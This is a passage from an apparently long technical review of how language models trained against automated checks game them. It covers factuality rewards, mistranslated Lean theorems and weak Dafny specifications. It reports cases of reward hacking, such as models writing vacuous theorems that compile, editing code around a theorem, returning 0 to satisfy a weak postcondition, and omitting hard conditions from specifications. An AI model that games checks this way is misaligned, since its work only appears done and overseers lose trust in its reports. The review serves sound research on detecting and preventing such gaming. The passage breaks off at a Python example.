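### Making padding unprofitable

Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the count of claims with a single verdict on the whole answer. Their program compares the answer with passages from up to ten web pages saved before training. The reward is 0 if a language model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

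Suppose the unsupported fourth claim in the earlier example contradicts a source. The answer then scores 0, and adding six true claims doesn't change that. If none of the four claims contradicts a source, the answer scores 1, and adding more claims can't raise the score but does increase the chance of an error.

For Qwen3-8B, this reward reduced the share of false claims in long answers to 37.5%, slightly better than the VeriScore reward, and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model dropped were mostly wrong.

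Both parts of the design seem to matter. When the researchers rewarded the share of claims that no source contradicted, the model again produced correct but less relevant statements. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold didn't prevent the loss of quality either.

The binary reward still doesn't check relevance. An accurate essay on immigration law would score 1 as an answer to a question about Leon Wildes, and so would "I don't know." A claim that the sources neither support nor contradict also passes, so this is a weaker support check than VeriScore. The model's answers stay useful mainly because training penalizes it for drifting from its original behavior. When the researchers made that penalty too small, the model switched to very short, uninformative answers.

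Li and colleagues address relevance more directly by using a checklist. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant details. During training, an answer gets credit for the checklist items it covers. If it states six of ten items correctly, contradicts one and omits three, its recall reward is 0.6 and its precision reward is 6/7, or about 0.86. An answer gets no credit for facts about immigration law unless the checklist includes them.

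The method combines the checklist with the truthfulness rating because each works poorly alone. With only the checklist, precision on LongWiki fell slightly below the original model's. With both, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's recall on LongFact rose from 0.412 to 0.686 and its precision from 0.788 to 0.808. True filler can still raise the truthfulness rating, because the rating is an average over every claim in the answer. The checklist also contains only what the original model could already generate, so it would help little with subjects the model has little knowledge of.

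A third approach uses the factuality score to prepare training examples rather than as a reward. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls its version calibration-aware generation. The method uses VeriScore to label each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removes or softens anything in the final answer that depends on an unreliable step, without adding new information. The model learns from these examples to label its own reasoning and build its answer from the reliable steps.

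In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. After training on such examples, Llama-3.1-8B's average VeriScore on five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to 71.8. Luo and colleagues also trained the same model with two other methods, and it scored 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with the binary reward. Training a model to delete claims is unlikely to encourage invented filler, but these results can't confirm that because VeriScore doesn't measure relevance. For the same reason, it could miss a real difference between the two rewards.

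### What a relevance filter throws away

One fix is to count only claims that are both supported and relevant, but Song and colleagues object that relevance filters also discard valid claims. When they ran SAFE's filter on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant and the rest were tautologies or weren't claims at all, so none were real filler.

One text answered a question about how castles looked at their peak and whether a few were especially beautiful. It recommended Castello Maniace in Sicily, and the filter removed the claim that the castle dates from 1232 to 1239. The date doesn't describe the furnishings, but it is reasonable to include about a castle the writer found beautiful.

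Amatya and colleagues found a similar error rate in a newer filter. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, the filter was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. They chose "irrelevant" whenever they were unsure, so the 55% is, if anything, an overestimate. The filler counts above are therefore probably too high, perhaps by nearly a factor of two.

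The filter's errors lose few relevant claims because it removes few claims overall. If the same error rates apply to the untrained model's Alpaca-Fact answers, then of the 4.0 supported claims the filter removes per answer, about 2.2 would be filler and 1.8 relevant. Of the 15.9 it keeps, about 0.2 would be filler. The filter would therefore catch about nine-tenths of the filler and lose about a tenth of the relevant claims.

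For measuring factuality, that is a good reason to report scores both with and without the filter. Losing a tenth of the relevant claims at random would do little harm in training, because GRPO compares answers to the same question and all of them would lose some credit. It would be worse if the filter kept removing the same kinds of claims, such as dates or historical background, because the model could learn to leave them out. The error rates could also change once training begins. Amatya and colleagues measured them on answers from models that had never been trained against the filter, and such training would reward whatever filler the filter misses.

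## Lean proofs of the wrong statement

A computer-checked proof can go wrong in the same way as the essay on immigration law, which was true and well supported but didn't answer the question about Leon Wildes. Lean's kernel checks whether a proof supports the formal statement more strictly than any language model does. But it has no access to the original problem in ordinary language, so it can't check whether the formal statement matches it. Lean can therefore accept a correct proof of a statement the mathematician didn't mean to make.

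A Lean theorem has assumptions, a conclusion and a proof. Before anyone can look for the proof, a person or a program has to translate the problem into assumptions and a conclusion. This translation is called formalization, or *autoformalization* when a program does it. Lean's compiler then checks that every symbol in the statement is defined and every expression has the right type. It accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof, so even a false statement can compile.

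Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the kernel the trust boundary of this process because people have to find other ways to check the original problem, its translation and the score a benchmark reports.

### An inequality that was too easy

In January 2026, a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results needed an inequality. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) recounts in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, mistranslated it into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, very quickly proved the mistranslated version. Lean discards the remainder when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 is 1, and the term *n*<sup>3/2</sup> had become *n*<sup>1</sup>. For *n* = 100, the term was 100 instead of 1,000.

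Tao took the blame, saying he had not reviewed Copilot's translation carefully enough because it compiled and "looked" right. The project corrected the statement, removed the proof and opened a new task for the intended inequality.

A person formalizing the lemma might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy or oddly stated, but Tao warns that an automated prover may not. He expects that someone would have found the mistake anyway when trying to use the lemma elsewhere in the project, and he still considers such tools a net benefit.

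As Tao notes, this safeguard works only if the final theorems are stated correctly. Nothing else in the project depends on a final theorem, so no later step breaks if its statement is wrong. Benchmark problems have the same weakness because no later work depends on them.

Sometimes an easy proof reveals an error in the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

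### Faulty statements in benchmarks

To see how common such mistakes are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench) and on modified copies of them. The checks produced 4,833 findings across about 10,000 problems. They could mechanically certify the fault in 398 of these findings, for example with a counterexample.

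Most of the other findings are warnings about arithmetic. Lean gives every operation an answer, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 for natural numbers. For each division, the program tries to prove from the assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and reports a finding if it fails. In a hand-labelled sample of 55 warnings from ProverBench, 42 pointed to real problems.

Neither total is an error rate, because both count a faulty problem again in every fork that contains it. Half of the certified faults (199) are also claims that one benchmark, ProverBench, declares as axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite the claim instead of proving it. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the rate. Its experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's.

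A mistranslation doesn't always make a problem easier. One exercise in ProofNet concerns a linear map *T* from a finite-dimensional space *V* to another space. The task is to show that *V* has a subspace *U* such that *U* shares only the zero vector with the null space of *T* (the vectors that *T* sends to zero) and *T* maps *U* onto the whole range of *T*. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional".

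The theorem holds even if *V* is not finite-dimensional, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it needs this assumption. If *U* is a complement of the null space of *T*, every vector *v* in *V* is a sum *u* + *k*, with *u* in *U* and *k* in the null space. Then *T*(*v*) = *T*(*u*), which is what the exercise asks for. In infinite dimensions, the existence of a complement depends on the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library includes. The Lean version is therefore more general, and proving it also proves the exercise.

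Dropping an assumption can make a statement false. An early version of a CombiBench problem required a proof that the midpoints between 997 points include at least 1,991 different points, but omitted the condition that the 997 points be distinct. If they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so no prover could have solved the problem. Dropping part of the conclusion weakens the statement instead. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality and finding when equality holds, but some Lean versions require only the inequality.

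Contradictory assumptions make a problem easiest of all. Another CombiBench problem is about an infinite word *W* made of the letters a and b. The word repeats with minimal period *N*, where *N* is greater than 2<sup>*n*</sup> for some positive *n*. To express "minimal", the Lean version assumed that no smaller number is a period:

$$\forall N' < N,\ \neg\,\text{Periodic}(W, N')$$

The statement mistakenly allows *N′* to be 0. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so by Lean's definition 0 is a period of every word. Since *N* is greater than 2, the assumption also applies to 0 and requires that 0 is not a period. Anything follows from this contradiction, including the required conclusion about strings of letters in *W*. One model found this proof, which involves no reasoning about the strings. The kernel correctly accepted it, because it is a valid proof of the statement as written.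 CombiBench has since corrected the problem, and requiring *N′* to be positive is enough.

FormalMath contains a shorter example, about a sequence whose terms *a<sub>d</sub>*, summed over all divisors *d* of *n*, give 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The original problem assumes this for positive *n*, while the Lean version also includes *n* = 0. Lean's list of divisors of 0 is empty, so the sum is 0. Since 2<sup>0</sup> is 1, the assumption implies that 0 = 1.

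These faults can push a prover's score up or down. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible to prove as stated. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, where both had solved none before. In ProofNet, on the other hand, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the scores. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, they can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is little reassurance. (Bugs in Lean or in the scoring software, which can let invalid proofs through, are a separate problem that developers can fix without changing any statements.)

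### Checking the translation

The simplest way to check a translation is to ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the problem. Mei and Douglas (2026) add three checks in *Beyond LLM Judge*. They developed these checks while translating the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work on special functions, into Lean.

In *back-translation*, one model translates the Lean statement into plain English from the code with its comments removed, and another compares the translation with the source. A single judge can recognize a discrepancy and ignore it, which is less likely when two models split the work.

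*Numerical sampling* picks values for the variables and calculates both sides of a formula. This can catch a wrong sign, but it can miss a domain that is too narrow, because the formula still holds at every point the program tries. It also doesn't work for definitions, limits or infinite sums.

The *vacuity test*, which needs a finished proof, replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and compiles the proof again. Normally the proof fails to compile, because it was written for a particular conclusion. If it still compiles, the most likely reason is that the assumptions contradict each other. The proof about the periodic word should still compile after this change, which would expose the fault. The program also looks for conclusions that Lean's most basic proof methods can prove immediately.

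For one formula in the library, back-translation and all the AI judges accepted an incorrect Lean statement, and only the vacuity test caught the error. The formula describes the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral in one quarter of the complex plane, listed by increasing absolute value. The Lean version listed all of them by increasing real part instead. That list can't exist, because it would have to start with the zero whose real part is smallest, and there are zeros with real parts as close to 0 as you like.

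But neither mechanical test suits Tao's inequality. The Lean version was true, so evaluating it correctly at sample points would find no counterexample, and nothing suggests that its assumptions were contradictory. Back-translation would have the best chance of revealing the mismatch, provided the model noticed that 3/2 was a whole-number division.

Mei and Douglas compared the combined checks with a single judgement from GPT-5.5 on three collections, with these results in percent:

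| Collection | Accepted statements that were wrong: all checks | Accepted statements that were wrong: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: all checks | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8 | 15.7 | 45.1 | 17.6 |
| Beyond Compilation (graduate-level problems) | 1.9 | 4.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 |
| ProofNet | 9.2 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 8.0 |

The special-functions set has 471 statements, of which 289 are wrong, some deliberately. The combined checks missed 5 of the wrong statements, and GPT-5.5 missed 28. The set includes past errors from the project in which Mei and Douglas developed the checks, so the checks may do less well elsewhere. The vacuity test could run only in part on the other two collections, because they had no finished proofs.

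Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on who reviews the flagged statements. Suppose a library has 1,000 new statements, 100 of them wrong, and the rates for special functions apply. GPT-5.5 alone would flag about 250 statements and miss about ten errors. The combined checks would flag about 500 and miss about two. Reviewing about 250 more statements to catch about eight more errors seems reasonable for a library that other people will build on, but less so for a large set of training problems. Mei and Douglas reduce the work by having AI agents handle the simple cases.

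Numerical sampling can also find errors in the source. In Beyond Compilation, it flagged 41 statements that the collection had labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all of them. Most were faithful translations of source claims that were wrong.

For problems with a single numerical answer, *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags a statement if a prover can prove it with two different answers filled in. The test flagged 5.4% of statements from three autoformalizers. Across all runs, two AI judges agreed that 187 of 225 flagged statements (83%) were unfaithful. The test misses a faulty statement if the prover fails to find both proofs, so the true share of faulty statements could be much higher than 5.4%.

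Even when a trusted Lean version exists, proving that it and the new translation imply each other is too weak a test, as Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq*. Lean's library is enough to prove that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational, so each fact logically implies the other, through a proof that ignores its assumption. Better provers make the problem worse because they can prove more statements outright. With two of the study's four prompts, GPT 5.6 Sol wrote compiling proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of 104 pairs that were not equivalent.

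Li and colleagues' solution is a program that accepts a finished proof only if the proof relies on the starting statement and uses a limited set of steps. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 others. The zero is less impressive than it looks. Of those 104 pairs, 88 were originally labelled equivalent, and the researchers reviewed them because their own programs had failed to accept them, although people made the final decisions.

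### When the model writes the statement

A prover is usually trained on statements that someone else has written. It earns its reward if the kernel accepts its proof, and it can't replace the theorem with an easier one. It may be rewarded for proving a faulty statement, as with the periodic word, but it didn't create the fault. This protection can fail if the prover is allowed to edit the code surrounding the theorem, which led to severe reward hacking in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) until the developers repaired the reward. A model that also writes the statement has much more freedom.

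Requiring a statement to compile can distort it even without training. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time and revises each translation until it compiles. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't compile such a step, so the system corrected it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

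*FormaRL*, by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), directly tests what happens when compilation is the whole reward. The full reward is 1 if a statement compiles and a language model judges it consistent with the problem, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on this reward, then repeated the training with each check alone. With only the compilation check, every statement on ProofNet compiled, but none was consistent with its problem. With only the consistency check, the model copied ordinary language from the problem into its answer. About 75% of the results passed as consistent, but almost none compiled.

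In the published example, the problem is to show that a holomorphic function (one with a derivative in the complex sense) is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model rewarded only for compiling code wrote a theorem named for constant real parts, with no assumptions and the conclusion "False". That theorem can't be proved, but the reward didn't require a proof. If it had, the model could still have earned it by writing a theorem with the conclusion "True" or with contradictory assumptions.

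This is clear grade-three evidence, since removing one term of the reward was enough to make the statements worthless. Huang and colleagues write that the model learned the trick quickly, unlike HERALD's search agent, which never learned to use its loophole. The likely reason is that short, simple statements compile more often than long ones, so the model could keep simplifying its statements without having to discover anything unusual.

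Adding the consistency check raised the share of first attempts that passed both checks from 2.4% to 9.6% for a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on a new set of advanced problems. Even so, the example published for the full reward is vacuous. Its version of "holomorphic" assumes, among other things, that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false for a single point. Its version of "constant imaginary part" requires only that equal values have equal imaginary parts, which is always true. Huang and colleagues present the example as a typical output, so the judge may not have accepted it.

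They also reviewed about 100 statements by hand to check whether training had led the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. An AI judge accepted 50.4% of the model's statements, and people accepted 38.8%. For RAutoformalizer, an existing model, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so there is no sign that this training made the problem worse. But RAutoformalizer is not the model they started from, and the judge in this comparison was usually not the one that had supplied the reward.

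A judge that catches most wrong statements can still accept one when a model gets many attempts. Huang and colleagues estimate that a small judge, which caught about 80% of deliberately altered ProofNet statements, would reject all eight of a model's wrong attempts only 16% of the time (0.8⁸), assuming its mistakes are independent. In their evaluation, they therefore sent the judge only the first statement that compiled.

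Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) allow up to 200 attempts in *CriticLean*, so they need a better judge. They trained the judge, or critic, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreeing with expert labels, and left the model that writes the statements unchanged. Training raised the share of wrong statements that Qwen3-32B caught from 75.2% to 85.6%, but lowered the share of correct ones it accepted from 96.0% to 88.4%.

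People then checked the results on 50 problems. Single attempts were correct 38% of the time, and retrying until the statement compiled raised this to 54%. When a statement also had to pass the critic's check, accuracy reached 84%. Some of that gain may come from leaving out hard problems, because in a separate sample of 500 problems, the critic accepted a statement for only 52.8%, even after 200 attempts.

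In *ReForm*, Chen and colleagues combined the two ideas by training one model to write a statement, criticize it and try again. The final statement earns a reward only if it compiles and a judge finds it faithful, and accurate criticism earns a separate reward. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the share of faithful statements from 49.4% to 57.3%. One older autoformalizer wrote statements that compiled for 62.1% of the same problems but were faithful for only 9.3%, so compiling can be very weak evidence of faithfulness on hard problems.

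Human reviewers also checked ReForm's output on two easier sets. They accepted 86.1% of statements on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, while the judge that had supplied the reward accepted 92.2% and 69.4%. The gap on miniF2F may mean that the model had learned some of the judge's weaknesses, but it could equally be ordinary leniency, since there is no such comparison for the model before reinforcement learning. ReForm has no version trained on compilation alone, so FormaRL remains the best evidence of the effect of that training.

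*Mathesis*, by Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), comes closest to rewarding a model for choosing an easier theorem. Training has two stages. In the first, a statement earns one point for compiling and another if an AI judge approves its meaning, so an irrelevant statement that compiles still gets half the points. In the second, a prover attempts the statements that passed both checks, and training on pairs of statements makes the model more likely to write the ones the prover could prove. This is a sensible goal, because faithful statements of the same problem can differ in how easy they are to prove. But a statement that is too weak will also be easier to prove, and the judge is the only safeguard against rewarding it.

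Yu and colleagues found that their model and the older Kimina autoformalizer sometimes produced statements whose conclusion was simply "True", and some of these passed LeanScorer, their more detailed AI judge. They excluded these statements from the final results and don't report how many there were. In one problem about showing that a sequence is arithmetic, Kimina also added the desired conclusion to the assumptions. Mei and Douglas's conclusion-swapping test could miss this, because the proof still depends on the conclusion, which has to match the assumption.

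On problems from China's university entrance exam, Mathesis's own prover solved 15.6% with statements from the first stage and 18.0% with statements from the second, but only 13.7% with statements written by people. Yu and colleagues suggest that the human versions spell out details in a style unfamiliar to the prover, or that LeanScorer accepted some bad translations.

The second explanation could matter a lot. In a separate test, about 6% of the statements LeanScorer accepted were wrong. At that rate, about 20 of the roughly 350 statements accepted here would be wrong. The gap between 13.7% and 18.0% is also about 20 problems, but the wrong statements would explain all of it only if the prover could prove nearly every one. On miniF2F, the same prover did better on the human versions (69.2% against 64.3%), so the model's versions are not easier in general. Reading the 88 or so exam statements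 that the prover solved would be a quick way to check how many are wrong.

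## Programs verified against specifications that say too little

Program verification has the same weakness as Lean proofs, since the checker proves only what someone wrote down. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer gives each method (a named piece of a program) a *specification* made up of preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which restrict the outputs. Dafny turns the code and the specification into logical formulas for an automated solver. If the solver succeeds, for every input that meets the preconditions, the method finishes and its output meets the postconditions.

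Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the example of a method that should return the largest number *m* in a non-empty array *a* of non-negative numbers. Its postcondition is

$$m \ge a[k] \quad \text{for every position } k$$

Suppose a method should return the largest element of an array of non-negative integers, but its postcondition only requires the result *m* to be at least as large as every element. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right answer is 5, but 14 and 100 also meet this condition. A method that returned the sum of the array would therefore verify. The postcondition should also require *m* to be in the array.

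A weak specification causes trouble even when the code is right. When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it uses the method's specification and ignores the method's body. If the specification doesn't require the returned number to be in the array, a programmer who needs that fact can't prove it.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) describe such a gap in IronFleet, a verified real-world distributed system written in Dafny. Its code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. When other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the system still verified.

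### A reward for verified programs

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny code for ready-made specifications. The 618 training tasks and 265 validation tasks were adapted from a collection of ordinary programming problems. Training used a variant of GRPO with eight answers per task. An answer scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if it changed the specification or used a command that makes Dafny skip the proof.

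The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, this peak means that between 53% and 58% of the answers passed verification.

Tan then read the model's answers to five validation tasks, saved at intervals during training. One task, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition "result >= 0". The model returned 0 and earned full reward. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value, so the model just called the function.

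Dafny verified the incorrect cowbell program only because the specification was too weak. The farm program is correct, but the task had given away the solution. Both make the model look more skilled than it is, but only the cowbell program would harm someone who used it.

Tan calls these the two dominant failures but doesn't report how often either occurred, and five tasks would be too few for a reliable estimate. The evidence that they became more common during training is indirect. The code the model added became shorter, and its answers soon settled into repeated templates. Before training, at most about 2% of its answers could have earned full reward, so it can't have been exploiting many specifications then.

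Some growth is therefore very likely, but a model that was simply learning Dafny would also solve the easiest tasks first, and a task that accepts 0 is among the easiest. The study clearly shows that a bad program earned a reward (grade two). It offers weaker evidence that training taught the model to exploit weak specifications in particular (grade three).

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks on difficulty, how well the specification matched the problem, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider benchmark, including 196 of the 677 from the original source. It also removed tasks that were too easy, so these figures don't show how many specifications were faulty.

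A new run on the filtered tasks started at a reward of 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097. The earlier reward was 0.581, but the drop doesn't measure how much of it came from exploits, because the new tasks were harder and required a different answer format.

Filtering also made it harder for the model to learn. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If each answer verifies with probability *p*, and failures all score the same, the chance that a group of *K* answers contains both successes and failures is

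$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If each answer passes with probability *p*, the chance that eight answers include both passes and failures is 99% when *p* is 0.5 and only 8% when *p* is 0.01. A weak specification raises *p* for a model that can barely write Dafny, so the faulty tasks may provide much of the training signal early on.

In a final experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model got up to four attempts per task, with access to Dafny's error messages. After training, it verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% at the start. Tan presents the result as a rise from 9.7%, which is a less fair comparison because that figure was the smaller model's average reward for a single attempt.

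### Two programs for one specification

Tan's filter depended on a language model's judgement. Silva and colleagues instead look for evidence that anyone with Dafny can check. Their *certificate of weakness* pairs a valid input with a second program that verifies against the same specification but gives a different output from the original program on that input.

One of their examples is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large. The postcondition again requires only a non-negative result. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 also passes verification, so the specification is weak, although the benchmark the method came from had labelled it strong.

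Their tool, DafnyCert, finds the second program by making small changes to the first, keeping the versions that still verify, and running those on generated inputs. It can also produce a *certificate of strength* by calling the method twice with the same input and using Dafny to prove, from the specification alone, that the outputs are equal.

DafnyCert automatically certified 3,570 of 3,910 methods from two benchmarks, and the researchers obtained certificates for the other 340 with more work. In total, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak. That rate is poor evidence about specifications in general, because one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, used a language model that was asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem.

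The errors in the labels are more worrying. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. People labelled the other benchmark and did better, but DafnyCert proved that specifications they had labelled strong were weak for 19 of its 218 methods.

This suggests that machine-written specifications are risky training data, even when they are labeled as reliable. *EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also used a filtered collection, with 67 tasks translated from Dafny to Verus, a similar language. But the paper used the collection to test a tool for repairing proofs, so the count isn't evidence about defects in training data.

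A certificate of strength shows that a specification allows exactly one output for each input, but that output may still be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one specification with this problem in the human-labelled benchmark. A weak specification can also be what someone wants. For example, if a method should return the position of the largest number and two numbers tie, either position may be fine.

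DafnyCert would also help with only one of Tan's two examples. It could prove that the cowbell specification is weak, because a program that returns 1 would also pass verification. The farm specification allows only one answer, so it would count as strong even though it gives away the solution.

### When the model writes the specification

A model that writes the specification itself can make verification easy more directly, by specifying too little. Yan, Che and colleagues studied this in *Re:Form* (2025) (unrelated to ReForm, the Lean system in the previous section) by training Qwen2.5 models to add specifications to existing Dafny code. They first trained the models on 3,000 examples, with specifications mostly written by Claude, and then used reinforcement learning with GRPO.

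When the model was rewarded only for compiling and verifying, more of its specifications passed verification, but their quality kept falling. The model left out conditions that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. This is grade-three evidence, because the researchers tracked quality during training and compared it with a second run that used a better reward.

That second run also rewarded a specification for being at least as strong as a reference. With *R* for the reference and *G* for the model's version, Dafny has to prove that

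$$R_{\text{pre}} \Rightarrow G_{\text{pre}} \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{pre}} \Rightarrow (G_{\text{post}} \Rightarrow R_{\text{post}})$$

The first condition stops the model from excluding inputs that the reference allows, and the second stops it from allowing outputs that the reference rules out. Adding this reward stopped the decline in quality and only slightly reduced verification success.

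After training with this reward, the largest model wrote specifications that verified for 14.0% of 300 harder programs, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning. The share of programs with specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

This reward is only as demanding as its reference specification. SpecRL gives the example of a method that searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification requires a match to exist whenever the method returns "true" but sets no condition for "false", so a method that always returned "false" would satisfy it. A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added a condition for the first item in the list. This made its specification stronger than the reference, so covering the other items would not have increased the reward.

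### Testing a specification with wrong outputs

SpecRL replaces the reference with tests. Before training, a program runs the code on sample inputs and records the outputs, and a language model suggests plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good specification should reject those. For the array example, where the code returns −1 if the array is empty, the tests might be:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Original specification | Specification that also requires *m* to be in a non-empty array |
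|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The original specification accepts 99 for an empty array because its precondition excludes empty arrays, so it doesn't limit what the program does with them. The improved version drops that precondition but still has no condition for the empty case.

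A specification gets 0.2 if it is readable and compiles, another 0.3 if it verifies, and up to 0.5 more, depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The original scores 0.625 and the improved version 0.875.

The same numbers show why verification alone is a poor reward. Suppose a model can write either an almost empty specification that is certain to verify, such as *m* ≥ −1, or a complete one that verifies with probability *q*. Without the tests, the almost empty specification gets 0.5 and the complete one averages 0.2 + 0.3*q*, which is lower unless *q* is 1. With the tests, the complete specification averages 0.2 + 0.8*q*, which is more than 0.5 when *q* is above 0.375. On hard programs, where proofs usually fail, the almost empty specification can still get the higher reward. SpecRL gives 0 to obviously vacuous conditions such as "ensures true", but a rule like that could easily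 miss *m* ≥ −1.

Huang and colleagues compared the two rewards using the same starting models. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 232 difficult programs, with eight attempts each, in percent:

| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Reference reward | 14.2 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
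| Test-based reward | 16.8 | 27.0 | 9.1 |

The test-based reward did best on all three measures. The middle column is hard to interpret because it is higher than the share of specifications that verified, so it must include some that failed to verify. A specification that rejects wrong outputs is of little use if it is also false of the program. When the researchers trained a smaller model without the reward for verifying, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs than those of any other version, but fewer verified than before reinforcement learning.

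Another of their results seems to conflict with Re:Form. They trained the smaller model without the test-based reward, leaving only the rewards for readable code, compiling and verifying. In single attempts, its specifications rejected 19.1% of wrong outputs, up slightly from 17.8% before reinforcement learning, so there is no sign that they became weaker. The ban on openly vacuous conditions may have prevented weakening, or the score may have risen only because more specifications compiled. So far, the evidence that a verification reward makes a model write weaker specifications comes mainly from one study.

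SpecRL treats whatever the program does as correct. If the array method had a bug and returned the first element, SpecRL would reward a specification requiring exactly that. Re:Form has a similar problem, because a specification earns the verification reward only if it matches the existing code.

Yan and colleagues also tried their trained model on six programs containing typical bugs. The specification verified for three of them. Dafny rejected the other three because it couldn't prove the intended behavior. Those rejections are useful to a programmer looking for bugs, but the training reward would count them against the model.

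### Specifications for real bug reports

The approaches above work on small, mostly self-contained programs. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, wrote formal specifications for 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Language models drafted them, and each had to pass a series of gates:

- The corrected code must verify, and the code from before the fix must fail.
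- Most versions of the corrected code with a small deliberate error must also fail.
- AI auditors try to write an incorrect program that verifies, and look for correct behavior that the specification would reject.
- Further checks test the assumptions about surrounding code and make sure that the specification doesn't reveal the fix.

One report concerned a plotting library that cut off parts of histograms. The specification requires a box around the plotted points to contain every point, and each side of the box to touch at least one. The second requirement serves the same purpose as requiring *m* to be in the array. Without the second requirement, an enormous box would pass.

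Good specifications helped Claude Opus 4.8 resolve more of the issues. It resolved 85.0% unaided, as judged by the projects' hidden tests, and an average of 95.1% with a specification from the collection. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the figure only to 88.2%.

When the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, which was no real improvement. As a separate task, the researchers asked it to write specifications, each with a program that verified, and had three AI auditors examine them. Only 56% passed the audit. Few were trivial, and the auditors found that an incorrect version of the specified functions could verify in only about 4% of cases. Far more often, in 42.5% of cases, the specification left out part of what the report asked for, for example by covering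 only two of the three functions involved in a fix.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a model writing a specification that its own code must meet. The model wasn't trained on that task with a verification reward, so the omissions look more like ordinary mistakes than reward hacking. Such a reward would encourage the model to leave out more functions, since it wouldn't have to prove them.

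Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the gates can't guarantee that a specification matches what the person reporting the bug wanted. The gates rely on the report, the human-written tests and a known correct fix, so they could miss a requirement that all three leave out. They also need that fix in advance, so they are suitable for building benchmarks and training data but not for checking a specification for a bug that nobody has fixed.

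## Tests that run the code but check little

Few programmers write formal specifications. Most rely on tests instead. This short Python function charges $5 for delivery, or nothing on orders of $50 or more:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
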